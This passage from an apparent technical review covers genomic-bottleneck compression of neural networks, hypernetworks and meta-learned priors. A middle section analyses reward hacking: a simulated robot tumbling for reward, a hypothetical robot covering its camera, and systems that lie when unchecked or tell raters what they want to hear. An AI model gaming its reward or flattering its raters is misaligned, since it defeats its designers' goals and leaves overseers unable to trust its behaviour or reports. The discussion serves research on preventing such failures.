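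In step 3, the g-networks minimize the difference between two sets of weights, and a small difference can greatly affect performance on the task. The task error influences the g-networks only indirectly, through the corrections that the p-network makes in step 2.

Deeper p-networks need another adjustment. An untrained g-network produces poor weights, and the resulting errors multiply from layer to layer until the p-network outputs only zeros and has nothing to learn from. For a nine-layer network, the researchers therefore started each round with a mixture:

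starting weights = ε × (trained weights from the last round) + (1 − ε) × (generated weights), with ε = exp(−n/20)

Here n is the round number. The trained weights make up 37% of the mixture at round 20 and less than 1% by round 100. The p-network starts each of the last 400 rounds almost entirely from weights the g-networks generate.

This procedure feeds what the p-network learned back into its genome, which real animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Their experiments can show that good networks with short descriptions exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them.

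### Performance before training

A p-network with random weights gets 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance, and ordinary training raises this to about 98%. With weights from GN30, the p-network scored 94% before further training. The table includes Shuvaev and colleagues' intermediate result for a g-network called GN20. All scores are for images the networks had not trained on.

| Task and generator | Generator parameters | Compression ratio | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
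|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GN30 | 1,973 | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST, GN20 | 1,353 | 470 | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST, GN5 | 613 | 1,038 | About 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, GN50 | 14,958 | 92 | 76% | 89% |

A network with 94% accuracy makes three times as many mistakes as one with 98%. Which generator is best depends on γ. If each parameter counts as much as 0.001 percentage points of error, GN30 has the lowest J. If each parameter counts ten times as much, GN20 has the lowest J, at 0.09 + 0.135 = 0.225, compared with 0.257 for GN30 and 0.271 for GN5.

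To test whether the generated weights helped only because they had a suitable range of sizes, the researchers shuffled them among the connections. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the innate ability depends on which connection has which weight. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so part of the benefit for later learning comes from the sizes alone.

CIFAR-10 is a harder test, with 60,000 color images in ten categories such as airplanes and cats. The p-network was a nine-layer convolutional network with 1,369,738 parameters, and 18 g-networks generated the weights and biases of its layers. Each weight's label gave its position within a filter and the numbers of the filters it connected. At 92-fold compression, the p-network started at 76% accuracy, then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

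The researchers also tried two Atari games. For BeamRider, in which the player shoots enemy ships, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning. A version compressed 492-fold began with nearly the full trained score, and performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves fewer than a thousand parameters. Results for Space Invaders were similar. These ratios are less impressive than they look, because an untrained network already had roughly half the final BeamRider score and the generator had to supply only the rest.

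### Why the generator can grow so slowly

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that a g-network can in principle encode very large p-networks, because neuron labels lengthen slowly as the p-network grows. As with transcription factors, b binary digits can label 2ᵇ neurons, so N neurons need labels of log₂ N digits. A g-network takes two labels at a time as input, so a first hidden layer of h units needs 2h × log₂ N weights. Doubling the number of neurons in the p-network adds only 2h weights to that layer.

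The human cortex, with about 10¹⁰ neurons, would need labels of 34 digits. A g-network with the same hidden layers as GN30 would then have 68 inputs and

(68 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 2,391 parameters.

A small generator could assign a weight to every pair of neurons in the cortex, whereas a list of the cortex's existing connections would take up hundreds of terabytes.

A g-network that can label every neuron can still be too small to encode a useful circuit. At 32 bits per parameter, this g-network holds 76,512 bits and can produce at most 2^76,512 different networks, however many neurons they have. Suppose a task required each neuron to connect to one arbitrarily chosen partner. Specifying the partners takes N × log₂ N bits, or about 10,000 bits for a thousand neurons and 20 million for a million. Over the same range, the input layer of a GN30-style g-network would grow only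 from 600 weights to 1,200.

The MNIST results show the same limit. All three generators used the same ten-digit labels for the same neurons, yet accuracy fell from 94% to about 79% as the number of hidden units in the g-networks decreased. More irregular circuits need more hidden units, and the formula does not predict how many more. In their preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues wrote that a g-network could wire arbitrarily large p-networks "without substantial changes in size". The published paper more carefully describes the size of the minimal g-network as growing with log N.

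*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* gives the best evidence that a generator can stay small as its network grows. Its p-network receives a stream of zeros and ones and outputs whether the sum of the last n digits is odd or even, for every n from 2 up to a maximum. Each time the network learns one length, the researchers add a module of 20 to 80 neurons and move on to the next length. A g-network with three layers of 16 units generates the connections between modules. As the maximum rose, the number of directly trained weights grew in proportion to it, while the g-network stayed nearly the same size.

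This task suits a generator unusually well because every added module performs the same operation as the previous one. The g-network uses learned labels of ten numbers each, so adding neurons to a module requires more information than it would with binary labels. The p-network's output connections still had to be trained, so the experiment did not measure innate performance. Some g-networks took much longer than others to start solving the task, depending on their random starting weights.

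### What a compression ratio omits

A compression ratio depends on how many unnecessary weights the full network has. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, report that a network with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights reaches 93% on MNIST after training. GN30 uses 1,973 parameters to generate a network that scores 94%. It is 322 times smaller than the network it generates, but only about four times smaller than the network with no hidden layer, which does nearly as well. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Their main result for a simulated running robot, whose p-network had only 6,092 parameters, used 4.9-fold compression.

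The compression ratio also excludes the architecture. The CIFAR-10 network's human designers made it convolutional, which greatly reduced the number of weights before compression was measured, and the g-networks did not have to learn this structure.

The count also excludes the labels. Listing them for all 1,594 units of the MNIST network would take 15,940 bits, or about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the parameters of GN30 at 32 bits each. A few lines of code can produce the same labels, but the labels encode which pixels are neighbors, information the g-network would otherwise have to store or learn.

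Compression also depends on the precision of each number. Liao and colleagues define the size of a set of parameters as a measure of the set multiplied by the average number of bits needed to encode each point in it. They mention methods that store large language models at 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. If the MNIST p-network also worked at 4 bits while its generator needed 32, the actual compression would be 322 × 4/32, or about 40-fold.

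The largest omission is the training data. Shuvaev and colleagues used 60,000 labeled images, about 47 megabytes uncompressed, to find the 1,973 parameters of GN30. Their 500 rounds amounted to about 83 passes through those images, roughly four times as many as ordinary training needed. For CIFAR-10, each round had ten passes, for a total of 5,000 passes. Compression moved the learning into the outer loop without removing the need for it. This can be worthwhile if many copies of the network start from the same genome, as animals of one species do.

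A g-network is a compressed prior, but its parameters summarize a solution that ordinary training on examples had to find first. Nobody wrote those parameters, and it is hard to tell from reading them what they specify. These limits matter to a designer who hopes to specify a disposition without relying on training data.

### Wiring rules as matrices

Barabási and colleagues used a more explicitly biological generator. They started from the Genetic Connectome Model, W = X O Xᵀ, but let the entries for gene activity (X) and gene interactions (O) be real numbers instead of zeros and ones, so that gradient descent could adjust them. They also gave the sending and receiving neurons separate activity matrices:

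W = Xᵢ O Xₒᵀ

For each batch of images, a program computes W, measures the network's error and passes the error signal back to Xᵢ, O and Xₒ. It then discards W and computes a new one from the updated matrices. Shuvaev and colleagues found this direct method too slow, but it is practical here because multiplying three matrices takes little computation. One version took 97 seconds to train, compared with 89 for an ordinary network.

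With G genes, Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs, the number of parameters is

P = G(Nᵢ + Nₒ + G).

For the MNIST network with no hidden layer, nine genes matched the fully trained accuracy of 93% but required 9 × (784 + 10 + 9) = 7,227 parameters, which is 92% of the 7,840 weights they replace. Five genes required about half as many parameters as the full network and reached just above 80% accuracy. One gene reached nearly 25%.

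This achieves little compression because the genome has to store each neuron's gene activity separately, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues assign labels by a fixed rule. The network is also poorly suited to this kind of compression, because a product of these matrices can have at most G independent patterns of weights, and a network with ten outputs may need as many as ten.

The researchers then let position determine gene activity. They placed the neurons of each layer on a 28 × 28 grid and gave each gene a bell-shaped region of activity, which takes three numbers to describe: two for its center and one for its width. A neuron at distance d from the center has activity exp(−(d/σ)²), where σ is the width. Real embryos use gradients of molecules in a similar way. With L layers encoded like this and one shared matrix O, the count becomes

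P = G(G + 3L),

which does not depend on the number of neurons at all.

Barabási and colleagues applied this to a network with 784 inputs, 784 hidden units and ten outputs, which has 622,496 weights without biases. It scored above 80% with about 0.025% as many parameters, a roughly 4,000-fold compression. That is about 156 parameters, close to the 160 for ten genes, calculated as 10 × (10 + 6). On nearly the same architecture, GN5 needed 613 parameters to score about 79%.

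The count again leaves something out. Ten output units have no natural place on a grid, so the researchers gave them random gene activity and froze it. With ten genes, that is another 100 numbers, and including them would lower the ratio to about 2,400. (A program could regenerate them from a short random seed, so whether to include them is debatable.)

They also compared their encoding with a non-biological one that multiplies a fixed random matrix by a small learned matrix. The two performed about equally well for the network with a hidden layer, so much of the 4,000-fold compression may reflect how easy MNIST is. However, the spatial rules did better than the random matrix on the smaller network when parameters were scarce.

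More demanding tests gave smaller compression ratios. Barabási and colleagues encoded a version of LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, that had separate filters for each position in the image and therefore 423,038 weights instead of the standard 61,706. With 29,457 parameters, the encoded network scored 96.7% on MNIST, compared with 98.95% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, it scored 52.5% with the same number of parameters as the standard network, which scored 50.6%.

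### Earlier indirect encodings

Researchers call a scheme like this an indirect encoding, because the genome describes how to produce the weights instead of listing them. The idea is much older than the term "genomic bottleneck". In 1990, the computer scientist Hiroaki Kitano evolved sets of rewriting rules that expanded into a network's connection matrix. During the same decade, Geoffrey Hinton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others searched for networks whose weights had short descriptions.

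HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues described in 2009, is the closest predecessor of the g-network. It places neurons in space and evolves a small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. Stanley had earlier used networks of this kind to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns, imitating the results of biological development without simulating its stages. Shuvaev and colleagues replaced the coordinates with binary labels and evolution with gradient descent.

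David Ha and colleagues introduced the name "hypernetwork" in 2016 for a network that generates another network's weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) explains that a hypernetwork usually has no target weights to copy. The generated network performs its task, and the error signal passes back through it to train the hypernetwork. The compression comes from using one generator for many layers. Wang and colleagues, who compressed learning rules instead of weights, count both HyperNEAT and hypernetworks as implementations of the genomic bottleneck.

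Neural developmental programs, which Elias Najarro and colleagues proposed in 2023, imitate embryonic growth more closely than g-networks do. A g-network computes each weight in one step, independently of the others. With a neural developmental program, the network starts from very few cells, and every cell runs the same small program, which uses signals from neighboring cells to determine whether the cell divides and how it connects.

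More recent generators are less tied to a particular network design. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a generator that takes as input a weight's position and a description of the architecture and task. The same generator design can produce networks for images, graphs, text and mathematical formulas. It can also produce the task network indirectly by generating another generator, with up to three intermediate levels. Zhou reports results competitive with direct training, whereas weights from earlier generators of this kind usually needed fine-tuning.

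### Language models and social dispositions

The two main studies, by Shuvaev and colleagues and by Barabási and colleagues, used tasks of perception and control: recognizing images, playing video games and moving a simulated body. The modular network added working memory. There appears to be no published attempt to use a genomic bottleneck to give a whole language model its abilities before training, or to encode a social disposition such as honesty.

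Several projects come close to the language-model case. Zhou generated networks that sort news articles by topic, a far simpler task than writing text. *Procedural Core* (2026) reports using weights from a small GPT-2-style model to initialize a language model with 124 million parameters. After training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the larger model predicted text and computer code better than one that started from random weights. This is evidence that a compact starting point can help a language model learn, but it does not show that the model could do anything useful before training.

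Other researchers generate changes to existing language models. *HyperZip* (2026) describes hypernetworks that output low-rank adapters instead of full weights, so the pretrained model still has to supply everything else. Two other approaches aim to save storage. Liao and colleagues mention a method that has compressed a LLaMA language model by computing each weight from its index and a small set of stored numbers. Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, quotes a similar proposal from Shuvaev to run a large language model on a phone by unfolding it one layer at a time.

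Encoding honesty would be harder than encoding digit recognition for reasons besides size. To minimize E₀, a designer must score the p-network before it has learned anything, but a network that cannot yet use language cannot be honest or dishonest. The MNIST generator also had labels for every pixel and every answer, whereas an untrained network has no unit for honesty that a designer could label. A g-network might one day compress an honest language model, but developers would first have to train that model to be honest, and the compressed copy could inherit any faults left by that training.

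## Whether compression improves generalization and prevents reward hacking

Compressing a trained network might remove some of its faults. If Zador is right that a tight limit acts as a regularizer, a small generator should keep the general features of a solution and lose the accidental ones. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this by retraining compressed networks on new tasks and observing how a simulated robot earned its reward.

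### Transfer between image tasks

The first encouraging evidence came from digit recognition, where Shuvaev and colleagues compared the patterns of weights that p-networks applied to the pixels. In the compressed network, these patterns varied along fewer dimensions and looked like detectors for edges at particular angles, whereas those in the uncompressed network looked more like detectors for individual digits. Edges occur in every kind of image, so the compressed network should have been the better starting point for a different visual task.

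A network that started with weights GN30 had generated for digits learned to recognize the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, which have the same format as the digits, somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights. Compression was not the cause, since Shuvaev and colleagues report in the supplement to their 2022 preprint that uncompressed digit weights also did worse than random ones. The same happened when they transferred weights from clothing to digits. They suspect that both tasks are too simple to make a network learn general properties of images.

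Results were better on a harder pair of tasks, in which the researchers trained the nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and then on photographs of house numbers. Learning the house numbers took about 20 passes through the training images from random weights, but only one from uncompressed CIFAR-10 weights. Weights from generators with 92 times fewer parameters did just as well. These generated weights had scored 13 percentage points below the fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, so what the generators lost mattered for CIFAR-10 but not for learning house numbers. This is the best evidence from the image experiments that compression keeps information that is useful across tasks.

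Generated weights did better than uncompressed ones only in the early layers. When the researchers transferred just the first layer and gave the others random weights, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with uncompressed ones. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, which are useful in many tasks. But for transfer in the opposite direction, from house numbers to CIFAR-10, the preprint reports no significant difference between generated and uncompressed weights.

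Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, even when the generators produced the transferred weights. The generators had evidently kept features specific to CIFAR-10, which they needed to score 76% on it. A bottleneck keeps the information that most improves the score for its size, and some of that information will be specific to the original task.

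### The running robot

The experiment most relevant to dispositions used HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The network receives 17 numbers describing the robot's position and movement and outputs the force to apply at each of six joints. The reward increases with forward speed, decreases with the force used, and does not depend on posture.

With random weights, the robot flailed in place. After several thousand episodes, or attempts, it sometimes ran normally, but more often it tumbled on its head or flipped over and slid along on its back. These methods often earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues describe them as reward hacking and a form of overfitting.

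The researchers then used g-networks to compress the network 4.9-fold, from 6,092 parameters to about 1,240. With the generated weights, the robot ran conventionally in its first episode and earned nearly as much reward as after further training. They saw no tumbling or flipping in robots with compressed networks, even after more training.

Shuvaev and colleagues next increased gravity by 50%. The compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred episodes, whereas a fully trained uncompressed network improved much more slowly. They explain that tumbling and sliding do not work well under stronger gravity, so the uncompressed network had to unlearn them first. This comparison is stronger than the first because both networks had already trained on the task, so prior training alone cannot explain the difference.

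Still, the evidence is thin. The learning curves come from four training runs. If a compressed network had an even chance of learning to tumble, all four would avoid it about 6% of the time. Neither the published article nor the preprint with its supplementary figures reports how many runs of each type involved tumbling, or defines "conventional" running precisely enough for someone else to count them. They also do not compare the g-network with other regularizers, such as a penalty on large weights. The 4.9-fold compression is much milder than the digit network's 322-fold compression, so it is not clear that a shortage of information prevented tumbling.

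The head start could also explain why the robot kept running normally during further training. A robot that already runs well can increase its reward by running slightly better, so it may be less likely to try throwing itself on its head. A robot that starts by flailing may discover tumbling before running. An uncompressed network that began with a good running style might avoid tumbling just as reliably. The head start would not explain how the g-networks came to encode normal running in the first place, but their training procedure might. Each round replaces the p-network's weights with an approximation, so a way of moving survives only if it still works when the weights are slightly wrong. Normal running may tolerate such errors better than tumbling does, whether or not it has a shorter description.

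### Whether tumbling was a reward hack

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment allows something it should not, such as a glitch the agent can exploit. Tumbling is the first kind, since the designers wanted running but rewarded speed. It might also be the second kind if the simulated ground makes sliding unrealistically easy.

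*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) takes a stricter definition from a 2022 paper, which compares the reward an agent receives with the true reward its designers have in mind. The received reward is hackable if it is higher for one way of behaving than for another that has a higher true reward. But tumbling and running often earned similar rewards, and nobody wrote down a true reward that included posture.

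If the rewards were nearly equal, the bottleneck only had to create a slight preference for one behavior over the other. The boat-racing agent that circled to collect power-ups is a harder case, because finishing the race would have earned it fewer points. The HalfCheetah result does not show that compression would prevent a hack that earns much more reward than the intended behavior. Compression could prevent such a hack only if the hack were too complex to encode, or if the penalty for its extra complexity exceeded its extra reward.

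### Weight noise and shared learning rules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* tested whether generated weights tolerate damage better than directly trained ones. Its networks learned to judge whether the sum of the last n digits in a stream was odd or even, and whether the latest digit matched the one n steps earlier. All modules had the same internal connections. The researchers either trained the connections between modules directly or generated them, and ran each method eight times at each of four module sizes.

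They then added random noise to the connections between modules in networks that could handle values of n up to 40. With fewer than 60 neurons per module, networks with generated weights kept significantly more of their accuracy. Larger modules tolerated noise better with either method, and generated weights gave a smaller advantage.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because *Distilling a Modular Reservoir* used the same absolute amount of noise for both methods although their weights differed in size. Noise of size 5 changes weights of total size 50 by 10%, but weights of total size 25 by 20%. If the generated weights were larger, the noise disturbed them proportionally less. Scaling the noise to the size of the weights would remove this difference. The experiment also had no unfamiliar task or reward to exploit, so it supports robustness to damage rather than better generalization.

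An earlier test of the hypothesis failed for a different reason. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) started with networks in which every connection had its own evolved learning rule. They expected that making many connections share a few rules would help a simulated walking robot adapt to a body it had not trained with. But sharing rules made the robot walk much worse even on its normal body, where the distance it traveled fell from an average of 928 units to about 3 at most. A different optimizer raised this only to 555.

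A robot that cannot learn its training task says nothing about generalization. Palm and colleagues concluded that the search had to solve two problems at once, finding good rules and assigning them to connections. They cite parallel work by Joachim Pedersen and Sebastian Risi that began with one rule per connection, then repeatedly merged similar rules and retrained the network. This greatly reduced the number of rules and improved performance in unfamiliar environments. A bottleneck may therefore work better when designers tighten it around a working solution than when they impose it from the start. (Palm and colleagues limited the number of rules but not the total information, since their method also had to learn which rule each connection used.)

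### When a hack is simpler than the goal

Even a bottleneck that works perfectly favors short descriptions, and the behavior a designer wants may not have the shortest one. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. It has four possible actions, including sweeping and covering its camera, so naming an action takes 2 bits. It also has eight sensors, so naming a sensor takes 3 bits. Suppose that three strategies all earn the full reward:

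| Strategy | What its description contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the camera | One action | 2 bits |
| Sweep if there is dirt, otherwise drive on | One sensor and two actions | 7 bits |
| Crash the camera's software with a sequence of six actions | Six actions | 12 bits |

(These lengths leave out the bits that specify the type of rule.) With a limit of 8 bits, compression prevents one reward hack, because the robot cannot use the software crash. The robot can still cover the camera, which is also a reward hack. If the designer tightens the limit to 5 bits, the robot can no longer clean properly, and covering the camera is the only strategy left.

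Compression should discourage HalfCheetah's tumbling if, like the software crash, it requires precise timing that takes many bits to specify, but encourage it if it is more like covering the camera. Shuvaev and colleagues did not measure how much information either way of moving requires.

Fixing the reward does not fully solve the problem. If the designer rewards the robot for the dirt it actually collects, but all the dirt during training is near the door, then "sweep near the door" earns the full reward and may be simpler than a rule that uses the dirt sensor. A robot that learned this rule would keep sweeping by the door in a house with dirt elsewhere. The reward is correct, but the robot has learned the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes this type of failure, goal misgeneralization, from reward hacking. Training the robot in rooms with dirt in other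 places would expose the error, but using a smaller generator would not.

### Whether simplicity favors good behavior

The best argument for simplicity is that good behavior is often more uniform than bad behavior. An honest system needs a model of the world and a rule for reporting what it believes. A system that lies when nobody can check needs both, plus a way to tell when it can get away with lying and a way to choose a plausible lie. If the two systems do equally well in training, a bottleneck should favor the honest one.

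But some competing rules are just as uniform as honesty. "Say what the rater will approve of" is about as short as "say what is true", at least for a system that already models its raters, so simplicity is no reason to prefer the honest rule. The approval rule also earns more reward wherever the raters are mistaken.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more formal version of this problem. They consider an observer who knows everything a person would do in any situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer has to explain the person's behavior, π, as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns goals into actions:

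p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. Someone who keeps eating cake may simply like cake and plan well, or may want to be healthy but have little self-control. The person might even hate cake and consistently choose whatever defeats their own goals. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the description, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the sensible ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply.

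In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the danger arises when a system infers a reward and then pursues it with a better planner than the person has. The argument does not imply that a system copying the person would behave badly, since all these explanations predict the same behavior. They also acknowledge that the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. The correct explanation could be the shortest in a suitably chosen language. A designer could therefore use a compressed prior to supply the missing assumptions, but would have to know which ones to build in.

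The same dependence on language affects neural networks, because a network's existing representations influence which patterns it learns easily. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how harmful behavior learned from training on a narrow subject spreads to other subjects. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

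If bad conduct had spread simply because "be evil" is a short rule, the format should have mattered much less. Open-ended prompts were usually closer to three of the four datasets, though, which may explain part of the correlation. Good conduct may have similar limits. A model trained to be honest in conversation might be less readily honest when writing code if it represents the two situations very differently.

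The argument from uniformity gives more reason to expect a compressed system to behave consistently than to expect it to have good values. A bottleneck may make it harder for a system to be honest in some situations and dishonest in others, but it could just as easily produce a system that always tells its raters what they want to hear.

### Separating compression from pretraining

The HalfCheetah experiment would be fairly easy to repeat on a larger scale. Researchers would first define tumbling, for example as the robot's body tilting more than 90 degrees from upright for over a tenth of an episode, and have a program count it. If compression reduced the share of runs with tumbling from 60% to 20%, about 23 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All conditions should have the same total amount of training, and several comparisons would help to isolate the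 effect of compression:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A generator as large as the p-network | Alternating between two networks prevents tumbling, even without compression |
| Random errors in the weights, as large as the generator's errors | Running survives because it tolerates errors |
| A penalty on large weights | Any regularizer would work |
| An uncompressed network that already runs normally | The head start prevents tumbling |

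The comparison with random errors matters most, because it still disturbs the weights repeatedly but does not require them to have a short description. If networks trained this way also stopped tumbling, compression would not be the cause. The case for compression would be much stronger if tumbling became rarer only as the generator became smaller.

Researchers could also compress a network that already tumbles, without training it further. If a small generator can reproduce tumbling as accurately as it reproduces running, tumbling is not the more complicated behavior, and there is no reason to expect a bottleneck to remove it. A final version of the experiment should reward tumbling clearly more than running, since a designer most needs protection when the hack is rewarded more than the intended behavior.

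## Architecture, starting weights and meta-learned priors

A g-network encodes a prior as a short description of a network's weights. A designer can also build a prior into the architecture (the pattern of connections between units) or choose the starting weights directly, without compressing them. Ordinary training changes the starting weights from the first step but leaves the architecture fixed.

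### How convolution builds in a symmetry

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Take a row of six pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 1, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbor on the right. The outputs are 0 1 0 0 0, with a 1 at the edge between dark and light. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1 1, the outputs become 0 0 1 0 0, so the response moves with the edge. A later layer that keeps only the largest output gets 1 both times. The network as a whole then computes a function f for which

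f(shifted image) = f(image).

This property is translation invariance, and it holds for any filter, before and after training. (In practice it is approximate, because patterns can slide off the edge of the image and many networks skip positions to save computation.)

A designer can impose this symmetry without knowing what a cat looks like, because shifting is an operation on pixels. Harm has no comparable symmetry. "The nurse gave him the injection" and "the poisoner gave him the injection" differ by one word, while two threats may have no words in common. A designer would already need a definition of harm to list the changes to a text that leave its harmfulness the same.

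Architecture can also control where information goes. Most language models block connections from later words to earlier ones, so a model cannot learn to predict a word by using that word as input. Similarly, a network that grades essays without receiving the writers' names cannot favor anyone by name, whatever its training data contain. It could still favor people whose style reveals who they are, and its architecture does not ensure that its grades are fair.

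### Networks that work without trained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, asked to what extent a network's wiring alone can encode the solution to a task. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. An evolutionary search began with very sparse networks and changed them by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing how a unit responds to its input. The search favored networks that did well across all six values and had few connections.

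The researchers compared the results with standard networks on three control tasks. The scores below are average rewards, and higher is better.

| Task | Standard network, random shared weight | Evolved network, random shared weight | Evolved network, best shared weight | Evolved network, weights trained individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | 7 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
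| Walking on two legs | −107 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Driving a race car | −85 | 375 | 608 | 893 |

The evolved networks are small enough to understand. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, connections from the cart's position push the cart back toward the center of the track when it strays. This works over a wide range of weights because the direction of the push matters more than its exact strength. The networks fail if each connection gets its own random weight, since some pushes then go the wrong way. Scores on the three tasks fell to 57, −46 and −69. Gaier and Ha had first hoped to find wiring that would work even with separate random weights. At one point they seemed to have succeeded, but a bug in their code had given all the connections the same random value.

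An evolved network with 1,849 connections, all sharing a single weight, classified handwritten digits with 82.0% accuracy on average when that weight was random, and 91.9% with the best weight. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, scores 91.6% after training thousands of weights. The evolved network's wiring thus held about as much useful information about digits as the classifier's trained weights.

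That information still came from labeled images. The search ran for 4,096 generations of 960 networks, so it evaluated candidate networks about 3.9 million times, each time on 1,000 training digits. The racing network also depended on earlier learning, because a separate pretrained network reduced each video frame to the 16 numbers that the evolved network received.

Wiring can also encode a solution when each weight has its own random value. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that scores each connection, keeps only those with the highest scores and never changes a weight. The resulting network performs well, but only with the particular random weights used in the search. Recording which connections to keep takes up to one bit per connection, so a large network needs a long description.

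### A circuit grown from mouse genes

Evolved wiring fits the task it was selected for. In *Structure as Computation*, Duan Zhou (2026) tried to get useful wiring from biological development, without a target task. Zhou inferred simple rules for how 15 genes switch one another, using data on whether each gene was on or off at ten stages as mouse stem cells became cortical neurons. A simulation then applied these rules to a single stem cell for 60 steps, during which cells divided, moved and matured. It produced 5,000 cells, including 85 mature neurons. Neurons connected if they were close together and had similar gene activity.

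Zhou used the resulting 85 × 85 matrix of connections as a fixed layer in a digit classifier and trained only the weights leading into and out of it. Accuracy was about 10% (chance) before training and 92.15% after one pass through the training images. Zhou concludes that development supplies a powerful prior for rapid learning.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The trained part has 784 × 85 + 85 × 10 = 67,490 weights, over nine times as many as the 7,225 entries in the fixed matrix. Zhou's formula also adds the incoming signal to the output of the fixed layer, so the signal can bypass the grown circuit. Without the circuit, the model is an ordinary network with 85 hidden units, which commonly exceeds 90% accuracy after one pass over the training data. A trained linear classifier can also exceed 90%.

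A random circuit is a good control for the grown one. Zhou reports that random wiring of equal density did not learn quickly, but gives no accuracy figures. The description of the grown circuit is also unclear, because it has 200,400 synapses but the matrix has room for only 7,225 connections, so each entry would have to represent about 28 synapses on average. The network's accuracy was at chance before training, so the circuit gave it no innate ability to recognize digits.

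### Meta-learning a starting point

Starting weights can help a network learn even if they give it no ability at first. Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced a way to find such weights in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). It has an inner loop that trains briefly on one task and an outer loop that adjusts the starting point. In notation close to that of *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), the two updates are

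θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

Here θ is the shared starting point, Lᵢ is the error on task i, and α and β are step sizes. The first line takes one training step on task i and gives the adapted weights θᵢ. The second changes θ in the direction that most reduces the total error after adaptation. The outer loop therefore has to calculate how changing θ would change θᵢ.

Suppose a network has a single weight and two possible tasks, with errors

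L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(θ − 10)².

Task A is best done at θ = 0 and task B at θ = 10. With α = 0.1, one inner step moves the weight to 0.8θ on task A and to 0.2θ + 8 on task B. The total error after that step is

0.64θ² + 0.16(θ − 10)²,

and its gradient is 1.6θ − 3.2. If θ starts at 8 and β = 0.1, the first outer update gives 8 − 0.1 × 9.6 = 7.04. Further updates bring θ down to 2, where the gradient is zero.

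| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 + 16 = 80 | 40.96 + 0.64 = 41.6 |
| 2 | 4 + 256 = 260 | 2.56 + 10.24 = 12.8 |

A starting weight of 8 is the best compromise between tasks A and B for a network that will never learn. A starting weight of 2 is much worse at first but better after one learning step, because it is closer to the answer for task A, which is slower to learn. One step covers only 20% of the distance to the answer on task A, compared with 80% on task B. Shuvaev and colleagues trained their g-networks for innate performance, which in this example would produce a weight of 8, whereas meta-learning produces 2.

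With enough training, the weight in this example ends at 0 on task A and at 10 on task B from either starting point. When the data allow only one answer, the starting point affects only how soon the network finds it.

### Distilling a preference for simple languages

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) interprets the starting weights from this method as a learned Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner judges each hypothesis by how well it fits the data and how probable it was beforehand. If meta-learning could transfer such a prior into a network, a designer could write down a preference in symbols and have the network learn according to it.

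*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One example is AⁿBⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from a Bayesian model that assigns higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of a recurrent network on one sampled language, and the outer loop then adjusted the original network's starting weights.

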